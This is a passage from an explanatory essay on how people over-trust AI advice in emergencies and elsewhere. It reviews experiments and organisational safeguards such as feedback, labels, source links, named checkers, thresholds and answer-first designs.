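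Highlighting may have worked better for the car buyers because they could follow up on a figure marked in red. Bo and colleagues' participants could not ask follow-up questions, so a red word gave them a reason to doubt the advice but no way to resolve that doubt. That can't be the whole explanation, because Buçinca and colleagues showed some people a notice whenever the AI had low confidence, and it made no significant difference even though those people could have looked at the meal again. Still, a mark on the sentence about the north road should be more useful to an officer who can radio a patrol than to one who can't.

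### Paying people and telling them when they are wrong

Most of these precautions reduced one error at the risk of increasing another. Shaw and Nave reduced both in their third experiment, in which 450 people solved puzzles with an optional chatbot. About half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others got neither. When people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, those with money and feedback rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed correct answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%).

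Participants who got money and feedback probably thought harder, since they did much better on the one puzzle that everyone solved without the chatbot (64% right compared with 42%). But thinking harder takes time, and this experiment had no time limit. An official in a flood is already motivated to try hard, so a bonus would probably add little. Even with money and feedback, people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers more than half the time.

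Shaw and Nave gave participants the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell which mattered. Feedback seems more promising for the officer, because participants learned within seconds that the chatbot had misled them and could be more careful on the next puzzle. But people in live events rarely get feedback that quickly.

### Rules for organisations

The safeguards described so far protect people who know they are using AI. In the Chinese ship case, the commanders saw only a report in the standard format. Organisations can protect such readers by labelling AI-assisted reports, linking claims to raw sources, naming someone to check them, and setting thresholds beforehand for when to check. Some organisations already have similar rules, but they are based more on judgement than on experiments.

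The case for labels rests mostly on common sense, because commanders can't look harder at a chatbot's claim if they don't know it came from a chatbot. The nearest experimental evidence is the reminder to verify, which helped with logic questions but not with jars. Labels would also become less useful if most reports carried them. Labelling the particular claim would be better, because readers would know what to check. Newsrooms can treat a chatbot's output as unvetted source material, as the Associated Press told its journalists to do in 2023. That guidance is also a judgement, but a sensible one given how often chatbots repeat rumours.

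Links to raw sources have more support. American intelligence standards already require analysts to describe the quality of their sources. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while source citations were associated with less overreliance. But a link helps only if someone opens it, and people who get news from chatbots rarely do. An agency could instead require the patrol's own words to appear beside the claim about the road, where the officer could read them in five seconds.

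Many rules call for a person to oversee the machine. Pentagon policy requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and the Financial Stability Board's proposed practices for financial firms include human oversight. The experimental evidence for simple forms of oversight is discouraging. Neither working in pairs nor an order to verify reliably reduced errors among the students Skitka tested.

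However, both students in a pair watched the same screen. A checker who tests a single claim against the raw reports, instead of working from the model's page, should do better, though none of these experiments tested that arrangement. Weak evidence supports giving the job to a named person, since students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors.

Thresholds depend on calculations such as the checking rule, and on agreement about how much risk is acceptable. Stock markets have used them for decades. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close normally stops trading for 15 minutes, so nobody has to decide during a panic whether to pause. But a threshold protects only against what it measures. This one measures falls, so it could not have slowed the rally that followed the false tariff headline.

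### Will people skip the check when it matters most?

People in a hurry skip steps, and checks are among the easiest to skip. Journalists know to confirm a headline before broadcasting it, but CNBC aired the tariff rumour within minutes because prices were already moving. Most emergency agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, yet experts think many staff use it anyway. A safeguard that works in a laboratory could therefore fail in a real emergency. It could even do harm if everyone assumes someone else has done the check.

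Agencies can practise beforehand with exercises, which can provide feedback that a real flood doesn't. For example, the organiser could put a false road report into a model's page, set a ten-minute limit, and tell the officer afterwards what she missed. Teaching Skitka's students about the two kinds of error reduced their commission errors by about a third, but not their omissions. It is less clear whether such training would still help in a flood several months later. Buçinca and colleagues point to medical studies in which checklists and pauses at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did.

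That is a good reason to build the check into the tool. For example, the tool could hold back its recommendation until the officer has entered her own choice of road. Swaroop and colleagues suggest adapting such checks to the person, because their exploratory analysis indicated that people who tend to rely too much on AI become more accurate when they have to answer first.

A tool might recognise people who overrely on a model from how they use the mouse and keyboard. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) explores this idea by planting misinformation in a model's answers. People who were less influenced by the misinformation tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after verifying the answer, while people who overrelied kept going back to the model's answer. But a careful officer with ten minutes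 may also keep going back to the answer because it is the quickest thing to consult, and the tool would then slow that officer down by mistake.

People can also avoid a tool they dislike. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An officer whose official system makes her answer questions first could open a free chatbot on her phone instead.

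Officials may be more willing to accept a check if it slows only a few actions, and one compulsory check is easier to remember than ten. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests small obstacles, such as an extra click, at critical decision points. Under the checking rule, a pause is most useful before an action that nobody can undo, such as sending a bus down a road that the river can reach.

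One well-placed pause seems the most practical answer to skipped checks, though no experiment has compared it with many pauses. Waiting can be as irreversible as acting, and a rule that slows only action makes doing nothing the easy choice, so the pause needs a time limit. An air-defence crew with 90 seconds may have no time to pause. Their safeguards have to come earlier, when engineers test the software and the crew practises recognising its false alarms.
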